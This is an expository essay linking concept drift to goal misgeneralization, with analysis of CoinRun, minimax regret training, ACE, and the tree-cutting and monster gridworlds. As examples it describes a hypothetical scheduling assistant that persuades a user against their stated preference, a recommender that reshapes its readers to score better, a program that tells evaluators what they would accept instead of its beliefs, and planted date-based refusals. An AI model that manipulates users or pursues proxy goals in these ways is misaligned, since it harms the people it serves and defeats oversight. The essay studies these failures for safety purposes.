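# Specifying goals that stay correct when deployment is nonstationary

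## Concept drift, goal misgeneralization and what joins them

Machine-learning systems usually encounter different data in deployment than in training, and two research fields study the problems this can cause. Researchers on *data streams*, sequences of examples that keep arriving, study *concept drift*, in which the data change over time and what a system learned earlier goes out of date. Researchers in AI safety study *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns to pursue something that coincided with its designers' aim in training, and keeps pursuing it just as skilfully when the two no longer coincide. The fields mostly use their own vocabularies and test problems, but they are related because drift often produces the situations that expose a wrong goal.

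### Concept drift

A spam filter makes a convenient example. Call each message $X$ and the correct verdict on it, spam or not spam, $Y$. At any time $t$ a joint probability distribution $P_t(X,Y)$ describes how often each kind of message turns up with each verdict. Concept drift is a change in this distribution from one time to another, and the distribution splits into two factors:

$$P_t(X,Y) = P_t(X)\,P_t(Y \mid X)$$

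The factor $P_t(X)$ describes which messages arrive, and $P_t(Y \mid X)$ describes the correct verdict on a given message. In *virtual drift*, only the mix of messages changes. For example, a spam filter might receive a wave of parcel-delivery scams after rarely receiving any, but those scams were always spam. In *real drift*, the correct verdict on a given message changes. After someone subscribes to a shop's newsletter, for instance, the same email that was junk last week is welcome.

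Researchers have not settled on one meaning of virtual drift. Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, trace the term from "any change in the inputs that forces a model update" to later definitions that require the correct answers to stay the same. They call drift virtual if every example seen so far would keep its old label. They also distinguish two kinds of change in the inputs. In *zoom-in* drift, the data concentrate in a region where earlier examples were sparse and the model's predictions were therefore only roughly right. In *expansionary* drift, the data come from a region absent from the earlier data.

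Drift also follows different patterns over time. It is abrupt when a new scam appears in large numbers overnight, and gradual when the new scam replaces an older one over several weeks while both circulate. Drift is incremental when spammers reword one template a little at a time, and recurring when tax-refund scams return every spring.

The distinction between real and virtual drift matters more for goals than for stream models. Cossu and colleagues report that people who build stream models have often treated it as unimportant in practice, because both kinds of drift call for an updated model. After virtual drift, whatever the system learned correctly is still correct and it only has to learn something extra, whereas after real drift some of what it learned is wrong, and it has to unlearn that part while keeping the rest.

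### Goal misgeneralization

The usual definition, from Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), has three conditions. In the new situation, the system keeps the capabilities it would need to achieve the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal better. The feedback it received in training must also have been correct, meaning that the designers would stand by every reward or label they gave. "Goal" here describes behaviour and implies nothing about an inner life. In the best-known case, a game-playing agent rewarded only for collecting a coin learned to run to the end of the level, where the coin had always been during training.

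Researchers call running to the end a *proxy goal* because it earned about the same score in training as the intended goal. Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical example that is closer to drift. Suppose a company trains a scheduling assistant before the Covid-19 pandemic, when users nearly always want to meet their friends in person. The designers intend it to arrange whatever the user prefers, but an assistant that learned to arrange in-person meetings would have earned the same approval in training. When the pandemic comes and a user asks for a video call, that assistant uses its considerable social skill to persuade the user to meet at a restaurant instead.

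Two other failures look like goal misgeneralization from outside. The first is a wrong reward, which AI safety researchers call *goal misspecification*. A spam filter scored only on how few complaints it draws about junk could do very well by deleting all mail, while following its objective faithfully. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have an imperfect objective and also generalize it badly. The second is loss of capability. A filter that sorts messages more or less at random because it cannot process their language has stopped working, rather than misgeneralized its goal. This failure is often easier to notice because the system tends to look broken, whereas the scheduling assistant still books tables on time.

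### What each kind of drift does to a learned goal

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Cossu and colleagues illustrate drift in this setting with a robot that touches objects differing in shape, colour and displayed symbol. The robot earns 10 points for touching a certain object. In virtual drift, a different object appears that the robot should leave alone, but touching the original one is still rewarded. In real drift, the robot is punished for touching the original object.

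To get goal misgeneralization, suppose also that every object worth touching in training was blue and showed a star. A robot that learned "touch blue things" would have scored as well as one that learned "touch things with a star". Virtual drift then introduces a blue object with a cross, and the robot that learned the colour drives up to it and touches it competently. The robot learned the wrong goal in training, and the drift revealed the mistake without any change in what people wanted.

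*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) formalizes this. A situation is *distinguishing* if pursuing the proxy goal there loses at least some amount $C$, measured by the intended goal. Training puts probability $\alpha$ on distinguishing situations and deployment puts probability $\beta$ on them, with $0 \le \alpha < \beta \le 1$. The dangerous case is when $\alpha$ is very close to zero, so that training hardly ever penalizes the proxy, and $\beta$ is very close to one. In stream terms, this is virtual drift with a fixed intended goal. It is zoom-in drift if $\alpha$ is small but positive, and expansionary drift if $\alpha$ is zero.

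The definition describes a single jump, but $\beta$ can be replaced with a value $\beta_t$ that changes over time. If the robot loses 10 points in each distinguishing situation by pursuing the wrong goal, and loses nothing elsewhere, its average loss per object is $10\beta_t$. At $\beta_t = 0.01$ that is 0.1 points, which ordinary variation in the scores could easily hide. At $\beta_t = 0.5$ it is 5 points. An abrupt drift from 0.01 to 0.5 would be hard to miss, but an incremental one could continue for a long time before anybody looked into it. If the distinguishing situations recur once a year, a system with the wrong goal could pass eleven months of checks.

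Real drift produces a different failure. When the original object starts to bring punishment, even a robot that learned exactly the intended goal is wrong. By the three criteria, this is not misgeneralization, because the learned goal was right until the intended goal changed. Such changes are ordinary. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed reinforcement learning systems should keep learning, lists changes in stakeholders' priorities, regulations and safety constraints. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds slower changes in people's values.

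It would be too quick, though, to equate real drift with a change in what people want. The correct response to an observation can change for other reasons, and a recent taxonomy helps to sort them. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, start from a single step of interaction. The world is in a state $s$, the agent receives an observation $o$ and takes an action $a$, the world moves to a new state $s'$, and a reward $r$ follows. The joint distribution of all this breaks into five factors:

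$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\,p(o \mid s)\,p(a \mid s,o)\,p(s' \mid s,a)\,p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

A separate mechanism produces each factor, and a shift occurs when at least one mechanism changes. The touching robot can illustrate each.

| What changes | Example with the robot | Kind of drift, from the robot's side |
|---|---|---|
| Initial states | Staff put out more blue objects with crosses | Virtual |
| Observation mechanism | A camera fault swaps blue and red | Real: the same image calls for another action, though the goal is the same |
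| Policy implementation | Engineers compress the robot's network to fit a cheaper chip | None: the robot has changed and its task has not |
| Transition dynamics | The floor becomes slippery and the old motor commands miss | Real, with the same goal |
| Reward mechanism | The designers no longer want the star touched | Real, with a new goal |

Only the last row calls for a new objective. A spam filter's accuracy or a robot's score would also fall in several of the other rows, where rewriting the objective would be the wrong fix.

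The taxonomy also separates what changes from when it changes. A mechanism may differ between training and deployment, change during operation, or both. Wibowo and colleagues treat these as *regimes* of one phenomenon, whereas earlier authors tended to treat them as separate problems. Most experiments on goal misgeneralization fall in the first regime and stream research falls in the second, so the taxonomy lets both fields be described in the same terms.

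The damage depends heavily on which component changes. In benchmark results that Wibowo and colleagues reanalyse, an agent controlling a simulated running animal scored 5,751 under normal conditions. Random noise on its observations cut the score to 901, while noise of the same nominal size on its actions cut it to 3,790, though they note that equal noise levels need not be equally severe disturbances. No method they examined did best under every kind of shift, so claiming that a system is "robust to distributional shift" without specifying the kind of shift is close to uninformative. Their framework scores an agent's performance before and after a shift and how fast it recovers. Performance can drop either because the agent has lost its skills or because it is skilfully pursuing the wrong goal, and these scores alone may not distinguish the two.

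### Drift that the system causes

A system can also cause drift. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, consider a news recommender whose makers judge it by how well it predicts clicks. It can improve by learning to predict better or by changing its audience. Inflammatory articles drive moderate readers away, and the readers who remain are easier to predict. This changes $P(X)$. If the articles also change what a given reader is interested in, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes too.

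Training details that seem harmless can affect whether a learner takes such an opportunity. In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program predicts two random quantities that average zero, so the best guess for both is zero. But guessing above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable afterwards, which reduces later errors. Programs trained in the ordinary way kept guessing zero. When the researchers added an outer loop that periodically copied the best-scoring programs and discarded the worst, many of the surviving programs guessed above 0.5, although the measure of success had not changed. In a simulated recommender, the same outer loop made users' interests drift earlier and further. Moving learners between environments, so that none benefited from changes it had made to its own, fixed the problem in the small tests but did not work well in the recommender. Krueger and colleagues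 class all this as a specification fault, because the metric rewarded accuracy however the program achieved it. Agent-induced drift can therefore accompany a poor objective as well as a misgeneralized goal.

Researchers disagree on whether data changes caused by a model's own predictions count as drift. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) count them as *performative drift* in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*. Wibowo and colleagues require a change in the underlying mechanism, so if readers respond to recommendations by a fixed rule, no shift has occurred under their definition, however different the readers look after a year. The wider definition seems more useful for maintaining a system, since the system meets changed data either way. But the right remedy still depends on the cause, which ordinary drift detectors cannot identify. To identify it, Gower-Winter and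 colleagues had to override the model's predictions with an arbitrary alternating pattern and check whether the incoming data followed, which amounts to running an experiment on live traffic.

### Where the mapping fails

The fields differ most on feedback. In the standard set-up for data streams, the model predicts, the correct label arrives before the next input, and the model is scored and trained on that label. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 100 studies, describes this test-then-train routine as a standard method of evaluation. A misgeneralized goal would not last long under those conditions. If the robot touched the blue cross, the penalty would raise its error rate and set off an alarm, and training would correct the robot.

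The designers of a deployed system know what they intended, but often nobody compares each action with that intention. Ratings or clicks may still come in, but they can be misleading. The user whom the scheduling assistant talked into the restaurant may give the assistant five stars. A detector that monitors the inputs needs no labels and might show that requests for video calls have become common, but it could not establish that the assistant was handling them badly.

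Whether drift is virtual or real also depends on what counts as an input. The pandemic example looks like virtual drift if $X$ includes the state of the world, because "arrange dinner with a friend, during a pandemic" is a new situation with its own correct answer. If $X$ is only the text of the request, the same words now have a different correct answer, so the drift is real. Both descriptions are legitimate, and choosing between them is a design decision about what the system can observe. A hidden change can also leave the inputs looking the same. Wibowo and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts on the left side of its world 70% of the time and has a truthful camera. Later it starts on the left 30% of the time, but the camera now produces a mirror image, so "left" still appears in 70% of the images. A monitor that compared only those images would detect no change until the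 agent began to move.

The terminology is also inconsistent. In work on data streams, concept drift is a change in the world's data, while goal misgeneralization concerns what a system learned and can be present for years even if the world doesn't change. Yet Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, uses "goal drift or concept drift" for a divergence between an AI system's internal representation of an objective and what people meant by it. Other authors use "goal drift" for an AI agent departing from its assigned task partway through. A search for either phrase therefore returns work on quite different problems.

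### Three questions about an objective, and how far existing work answers them

If conditions keep changing, a system's designers need to work out how to *specify* an objective so that it stays correct, or so that it is clear when it no longer is. They also need to work out how to *monitor* whether the system still pursues what they intended, and how to *update* the objective or the system without doing new damage.

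Little research has combined work on concept drift and goal misgeneralization to address these questions. No published work appears to have tested whether a drift detector raises an alarm in time when a system has a misgeneralized goal. There are related results, most of them from 2025 and 2026.

*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, treats alignment as a target that drifts. It proposes a training objective with one term for current preferences and another, weighted by a factor $\lambda$, that keeps the model close to its earlier approved behaviour. No single $\lambda$ suits both kinds of drift, because a strong hold preserves behaviour that is still right under virtual drift but has become wrong under real drift. *Controllable AI* (2026) observes that a reward learned from human judgements can go stale, or the system can learn to exploit it. Tying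 the system to a trusted earlier version limits how far it strays in either case but fixes neither problem.

Monitoring has borrowed more directly from stream research. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (2025) inserts artificial deviations from the specification into the logs of simulated AI agents, then scores monitors on detection delay and false alarms, much like drift detectors. *SAHOO* (2026) combines four measures of change in a model's outputs, including changes in meaning and vocabulary, into a "Goal Drift Index". Both approaches look for a system that starts to behave differently, but the robot that touches blue things follows the same rule throughout, even as the objects change. Such an index might still move because new inputs produce new outputs, but it would also move for a well-behaved robot. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In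 Military Command and Control* (2026) finds that current testing has no standard criterion for goal drift. It considers it an open problem how to distinguish drift from acceptable adaptation, such as a change of priorities after new intelligence.

There are reasons to doubt that frequent retraining, the obvious answer to the third question, is enough. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal hypothesize that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough successive modifications, even if each one selects for alignment, so long as the metrics are fixed and unreliable. Their support for this is mostly conceptual. The closest thing to a direct link between the two fields is an experiment in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026). The experimenters labelled each task with a year from 2024 to 2027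 and gave a language model a mixture of behaviours, each of which answers tasks up to a certain year and refuses later ones. After the initial training, the behaviour with the 2024 cutoff dominated. One round of further training, representing regular updates on recent tasks, moved the model mainly to the 2025 cutoff, and another moved it to 2026. Each update removed the refusals already found but left those for the next year in place. The set-up is artificial because the experimenters planted the behaviours, and refusing tasks after a certain year is a limited example of a goal. Still, the experiment shows how regular updates can keep a system correct on the tasks it has feedback for while leaving it wrong on the next one.

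Retraining may also leave the old goal partly in force. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained small agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze and retrained most of them on a different one. They then tested all 108 agents on pairs of objects the agents had not been trained to choose between. A single score per object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Features of the original goal kept their value to the agents after retraining, even when the new goal did not include them. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued it more than before and learned less about the new feature. Larger systems may behave differently from these toy agents. But if the touching robot's designers moved the reward from blue stars to blue circles, this evidence suggests that retraining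 would strengthen the robot's preference for blue and teach it less about circles than if the new objects had been another colour.

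## CoinRun: a learned goal that fails when the coin moves

An agent trained on CoinRun, a simple video game, learned to run to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin. In the game, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a gold coin. Software generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing one route. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) always put the coin at the far right in training, next to a wall. Reaching it earned 10 points, the only reward, and ended the level. They trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place.

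The agents mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. In stream terms, moving the coin is expansionary virtual drift, because a coin earned 10 points wherever it stood but was always at the right-hand end in training. The experimenters could see a missed coin at once, but the agents had stopped learning by then and couldn't learn from it. Mistakes did no lasting harm, because anyone could restart the level or train a new agent.

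### What the agents had learned

An agent that always ends up at the right-hand wall might have learned to go right or to go to the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right.

The training method uses an *actor*, which chooses moves, and a *critic*, which predicts future reward to help train the actor. The critic had learned something different from the actor, though. It predicted the most reward just in front of the wall, and across 950 images its predictions were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. An engineer who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's output would have expected the agent to stop at the wall.

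Langosco and colleagues also propose a test that can, in principle, distinguish a wrong goal from a lost skill. It compares how well an agent's path is explained by pursuit of some goal and by a fixed rule for reacting to whatever lay in front of the agent. On paths they constructed in a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a direct route to the wrong square was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random after the starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so the test is not yet much use for monitoring a real product.

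### How much variety is enough

The obvious remedy is to move the coin in some training levels. When Langosco and colleagues did this in just 2% of them, agents missed the coin far less often in the test, and moving it more often helped further. (Even agents trained only on the fixed coin missed it less often than a policy that could not see it would have, so "ignored the coin" slightly overstates the failure.)

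The 2% figure is not a safe general rule. The experimenters tested no share between zero and 2%, and a related experiment showed that a proxy can survive training that contradicts it fairly often. In that experiment, a mouse searched a maze for cheese placed at random within a region around the top right corner. As the experimenters enlarged the region, the mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

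Designers also can't easily predict which proxy an agent will learn. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young also trained agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, but found that shape usually mattered more than colour. A designer who had read only one of these studies might have varied the wrong feature in training.

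### Why a good average score is compatible with the wrong goal

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes a way to find the revealing situations without knowing the proxy in advance. Its central quantity is *regret*, the amount by which an agent falls short of the best possible score. Write $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ for the average score of a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$, measured by the intended goal $R$. The regret is then

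$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal under the proxy falls more than $C$ short under the intended goal. One such policy is enough because a proxy can leave some behaviour open. For example, a mouse whose only goal is to visit the corner may or may not go to the cheese afterwards. In a *non-distinguishing* level, every policy that is optimal under the proxy is also optimal under the intended goal.

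A share $\alpha$ of training levels and a share $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing. The first theorem concerns ordinary training, which maximizes the average score. Real training never finds the exact maximum, so the theorem assumes it stops within $\varepsilon$ of it, with scores scaled from 0 to 1. A policy with the wrong goal gets the maximum score on the non-distinguishing levels, so even if it scores 0 on all the others, its average falls short of the maximum by at most $\alpha$. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training can end with that policy, which then loses more than $\beta C$ on average in deployment. For example, with $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta = 0.9$ and $C = 0.5$, the policy loses at most 0.001 in training and more than 0.45 in deployment. The theorem shows only that this can happen; whether it does depends on which goals the network learns most easily.

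The second theorem concerns *minimax regret*. Here an adversary, usually another program, chooses the mix of levels on which the policy has the most regret, and training tries to make that worst case as small as possible. The proof is short:

1. The deployment mix is one that the adversary could have chosen, so the policy's regret in deployment is no greater than its worst-case regret.
2. Training brings the worst-case regret to within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable value.
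3. That smallest value is zero, because a policy that can see which level it is in could in principle play every level perfectly.

So the policy loses at most $\varepsilon$ in deployment, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. Conversely, any policy that stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best score under every mix is an approximate minimax-regret policy.

Minimizing regret is different from preparing for the levels with the lowest scores. An adversary that looks for low scores can choose mazes where walls cut off the cheese, and the agent learns nothing from these. When the researchers tried this, such mazes made up around 80% of the adversary's stored levels for most training mixes. Regret in an unsolvable maze is zero, so keeping one does not help an adversary maximize regret.

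The guarantee depends on strong assumptions: the adversary can produce distinguishing levels, the reward in those levels is correct, and the policy can observe everything relevant about the level. If two levels look the same but require opposite actions, as with the hidden mirror image in the previous section, no policy can do well in both. The guarantee then weakens by an amount that depends on how much regret is unavoidable.

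Correct rewards may be the hardest assumption to satisfy outside a game. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. Its developers can check answers about temperature but have no record of sunshine. Friedl, Ward and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce a program that reports its real beliefs, even if all the feedback is correct, because a program that gives whatever answer its evaluators would judge true can do equally well in training. An adversary could generate any number of questions about sunshine, but nobody could score the answers directly.

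### Where the method worked and where it failed

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* used three small maze games. In *Cheese in the Corner*, the proxy goal is to reach the top left corner. In *Cheese on a Dish*, it is to reach a dish that usually has the cheese on it. In *Keys and Chests*, the agent earns reward only for opening chests but may learn to value the keys for their own sake. The researchers varied the share of training levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the agents mostly on such levels.

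Ordinary training on random levels produced the wrong goal until the share reached about 10% in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The agents had still learned to act competently, since they did well on the usual levels and pursued the proxy skilfully on the others. Longer training helped somewhat. In Cheese on a Dish, agents trained with a share of 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match the results of most regret-based methods after 200 million.

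The simpler regret-based method stores the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL, the more advanced method, also makes small random edits to stored levels and keeps the edited versions that produce high regret. All the regret-based methods learned the right goal in Cheese in the Corner at a share of 1%, where ordinary training failed. When the researchers gave ACCEL exact regret values, it was robust in all three games at every positive share tested, but training took roughly twice as long in the two cheese games.

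Exact regret is rarely available, however, because calculating it requires knowing the best possible score in every level. In place of that score, the practical version used the highest score the agent had ever achieved in the level. In Keys and Chests, distinguishing levels contain few chests and an agent is unlikely to score well by luck, so the estimate missed much of the regret and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) finds that current approximations are still insufficient, both for identifying the most difficult levels and for training programs that generate levels.

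All the practical methods also failed when distinguishing levels were rare enough, and maps of performance by cheese position showed that an otherwise good agent failed when the cheese was in certain places. When the training mix had no distinguishing levels, ACCEL succeeded only if its edits could create them, for example by moving the cheese. Adding or removing walls alone cannot create them.

Another test is relevant to gradual change. During training, the researchers kept the moved cheese within a small region around the corner, then tested agents with the cheese anywhere in the maze. Ordinary training did poorly for every size of region. The regret-based methods did well sometimes but not reliably, which suggests that an agent can learn the right goal from situations milder than those it will meet later.

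### A worked example: the coin moves a little more often each week

These experiments compare one training mix with one test mix. To see what gradual drift would add, suppose a company deploys a CoinRun agent that learned the wrong goal. The numbers here are illustrative. The agent plays 1,000 levels a week and loses 10 points in each distinguishing level. At launch, 0.1% of levels are distinguishing, and the share rises by 0.5 percentage points a week for reasons unrelated to the agent's behavior.

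The company tests the agent on 1,000 levels before launch. The probability that none of them is distinguishing is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, in which case the test cannot reveal the wrong goal. Testing about 3,000 levels would lower that probability to 5%. But even a perfect measurement would show an average loss of only 0.01 points per level, and the company might reasonably decide to launch.

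The agent loses $10 + 50w$ points in week $w$, where launch week is week 0. Its total loss through week $w$ is $(w+1)(10+25w)$, which grows roughly with the square of time.

| Week | Share of distinguishing levels | Points lost that week | Points lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 60 | 70 |
| 4 | 2.1% | 210 | 550 |
| 10 | 5.1% | 510 | 2,860 |
| 26 | 13.1% | 1,310 | 17,820 |
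| 52 | 26.1% | 2,610 | 69,430 |

If the share had stayed at its launch value, the total at week 52 would have been 530 points. The launch test measured the loss at one point on the path, and the actual loss was about 130 times what that measurement implied.

Repeating the test helps a great deal if somebody checks the results against the intended goal. By week 1, the chance that 1,000 levels include no distinguishing one has already fallen to about 0.2%. Somebody who looks only at the overall score will notice the problem later. If the agent also failed 5% of levels for ordinary reasons, such as running into an enemy, the number of failures would vary by about seven from week to week by chance, and the six distinguishing levels in week 1 would hardly show. Week 4 would have about 20 extra failures, roughly three times the normal variation.

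The company could also retrain on recent levels, if those came with correct rewards. In week 4, the live share passes the 2% that greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. If the game behaved more like Cheese in the Corner, ordinary training would need about 10%, which the live share reaches in week 20, after the agent has lost 10,710 points. But these thresholds come from agents trained from scratch, and Brown and Young's results suggest that an agent that already has the wrong goal could keep part of it through retraining.

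Minimax regret looks better suited to drift, because its guarantee holds for every mix of levels, including each week's. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ on the 0-to-1 scale, the agent would lose at most 10 points in any week and 530 by week 52, however fast the share rose. The company would need a level generator that can already produce every situation that will arise, though it would not need to predict how the mix will change. A generator that always puts the coin at the right offers no protection from week 0 onwards. The guarantee also assumes that the intended goal stays fixed. If players started to want the agent to leave coins alone, worst-case training would have prepared it for the wrong task.

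### The claim that concept extrapolation solved CoinRun

All these remedies need correct rewards in levels that distinguish getting the coin from going right. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) claim to have solved the problem without such rewards. Their approach, *concept extrapolation*, extends the concepts an agent learned in training to new environments. The agent collects data, without reward, from 50 levels with the coin in random places. An algorithm called ACE compares these levels with the training data and produces two candidate reward functions, which turned out to correspond to going right and getting the coin. A person then looks at one typical image for each function and picks the correct function. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on the new kind of level, using the chosen function as its reward.

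Across 50,000 test levels, a simple program that always moved or jumped to the right got the coin 55.50% of the time, because the coin was often in its way. An agent with standard training reached 59.13%, a gain of 3.6 percentage points over that program, and ACE reached 71.70%, a gain of 16.2. A "prudent" version of ACE, which skipped the human choice and pursued the average of the two candidate rewards, reached 65.42%. In one level, the ACE agent jumped past the coin and then went back for it, while the standard agent kept jumping against the wall.

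This is evidence that unlabelled examples and one human answer can correct a goal, but the problem is not solved. The agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and Armstrong and colleagues call success in one test environment "a good start". The paper gives no result for an agent trained with true rewards on moved coins, so it is hard to tell how many of those misses were avoidable. It also gives no result for an agent that had the same extra training without the new reward function, although that training was only 100,000 steps, compared with the original 200 million. The scores are not directly comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline. ACE is also proprietary, which makes the result difficult for others to check.

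Press coverage made the method sound more autonomous than it was. Kahn (2023), in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, described ACE as testing for itself which objective best fits the new data, but the 71.70% result relied on a person's choice. Kahn did note that the achievement still had to hold up in real-world testing. Armstrong told Kahn that the method already made good progress with about half as many examples, and that the company wanted the system to find the right objective the first time it encountered unfamiliar data.

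Slow drift would make this harder, because the early data contain few revealing examples. Armstrong and colleagues say that ACE uses *diversification*, which means finding several explanations that all fit the training data but disagree on new, unlabelled data. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues tested two published methods of this kind on images in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023). In one task, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph, and in training a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. The methods' ability to separate the two cues depended heavily on how often the cues agreed in the unlabelled data. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the rate of agreement moved away from the one that suited each method best, and it fell to chance as agreement approached 100%. Using more than two explanations did not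 meaningfully help.

Nobody outside the company can say whether ACE has the same weakness. In the worked example, the agent would have met 55 distinguishing levels by the end of week 4, slightly more than the 50 levels ACE used. But they would be scattered among 5,000 levels, and in about 99% of those, going right would still lead to the coin. Somebody would probably have to pick out the unusual levels first.

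## The tree-cutting agent: learning without end in a world it changes

The CoinRun agents had stopped learning by the time the coin moved. Shah and colleagues' *Goal Misgeneralization* tests whether continued learning corrects this kind of failure, using an agent that never stops learning. In *Tree Gridworld*, the agent moves around a ten-by-ten grid that starts with ten trees, and it earns one point for each tree it cuts down. Nobody resets the grid and there is no separate test phase, so everything the agent does tests what it has learned so far. Trees grow back faster when more of them are standing, so the best strategy is to cut sparingly when they are scarce. The agent first learned to cut fast. It wiped out the trees in most of its worlds and learned to cut sparingly only after a long period of almost no reward.

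### The regrowth rule

When $n$ trees are standing and $n$ is below ten, the chance that a new one appears in a given step is

$$r(n) = \max\left(r_{\min},\; r_{\max}\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log(1+10)}\right)$$

In the main experiment $r_{\max}$ was 0.3 and $r_{\min}$ was one in a million. The formula gives these values:

| Trees standing | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait for a new tree |
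|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.288 | 3.5 steps |
| 5 | 0.224 | 4.5 steps |
| 3 | 0.173 | 5.8 steps |
| 1 | 0.087 | 11.5 steps |
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1,000,000 steps |

If the agent leaves the last tree standing, the forest grows back to ten trees in about 49 steps on average, but if it cuts that tree, the next one takes about a million steps to appear. The regrowth rule also limits long-run reward, because the agent cannot keep cutting trees faster than they grow. It can sustain at most about 0.29 points per step with nine trees standing, and 0.09 with one.

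The designers would endorse every point the agent received, since they want it to cut as many trees as possible over the whole run. But the agent gets the point for cutting the last tree immediately, while the points it loses by doing so would have come over a very long time afterwards.

For efficiency, the researchers ran the agent in 256 copies of the world at once, and each copy fetched the latest policy every 128 steps. The copies probably also helped the agent recover. If all 256 worlds were bare, a tree would still appear in one of them about every 3,900 steps, whereas an agent with a single world would have to wait for a tree to appear in that one.

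### From incompetence to restraint

To track what the agent had learned, Shah and colleagues took its policy from various points in training and measured its "affinity" for trees. They ran each policy for 200 steps, keeping the number of trees fixed by replacing any it cut. A score of 0 means it cut about as many trees as an agent moving at random, and 1 means it cut as many as an agent that always went for trees.

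The paper marks four points in the agent's history, A to D. At A the agent moves at random and rarely cuts anything, so most worlds have ten trees. Its reward rises as it learns to reach them. At B it still seeks trees when only one to three are left, and most worlds become bare. At C its affinity is close to zero when one to three trees are left, and both the forest and the reward recover. At D its affinity stays close to zero with up to six trees and rises sharply at seven, and the worlds usually have six to nine trees.

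Until shortly before B, the agent was so unskilled that getting better at cutting always increased its reward. Its experience therefore fitted "cut as fast as possible" about as well as "cut sustainably". The situations that distinguish these goals are nearly bare grids, which the agent produced by becoming competent. This is agent-induced drift, and it is virtual because leaving the last tree alone was the right response all along. Pursuing the proxy goal makes the distinguishing situations more common, whereas in the coin example their share rose for reasons unrelated to the agent.

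Shah and colleagues also set $r_{\min}$ to zero. The agent again wiped out the trees, and this time it never recovered. A mistake is *recoverable* if later behaviour can restore what it destroyed, and *irreversible* otherwise. The mistake in the main experiment is recoverable in principle, but a bare world has only about a 1% chance of growing a tree over 10,000 steps. For a system used for that long, the two variants would differ little in practice.

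The variants also follow the same rule as long as at least one tree is standing, so the agent could not learn which variant it was in from any amount of experience with a living forest.

The experiment shows that this failure can happen, but not how often. The published plot shows one randomly chosen run, and the researchers report the same pattern in others. According to their post *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, they first planned a more complicated never-ending game, could not find an algorithm that learned it, and simplified it until the agent learned. They did not release the code. *Reproducing the tree gridworld for investigating goal misgeneralization* (2024) describes a version that a student built from the paper's description. An agent could train in it, but the student had not yet replicated the result.

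### Monster Gridworld: the same agent, left running for longer

An agent can also cause drift after it has stopped learning. In *Monster Gridworld*, also from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent moves around a grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gains one point for each apple and loses one for each encounter with a monster. If it is carrying a shield when it meets a monster, it loses no points, and the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields earn no points.

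The researchers trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, then ran all of them for 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so collecting shields makes sense. After that, the agents have often destroyed every monster, and shields are useless. Agents trained on 25-step episodes still kept collecting shields and gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. They did eat some apples, and their behaviour was between pursuing the intended goal and always preferring shields. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had encountered grids without monsters, and they behaved almost identically to those trained on 200-step episodes.

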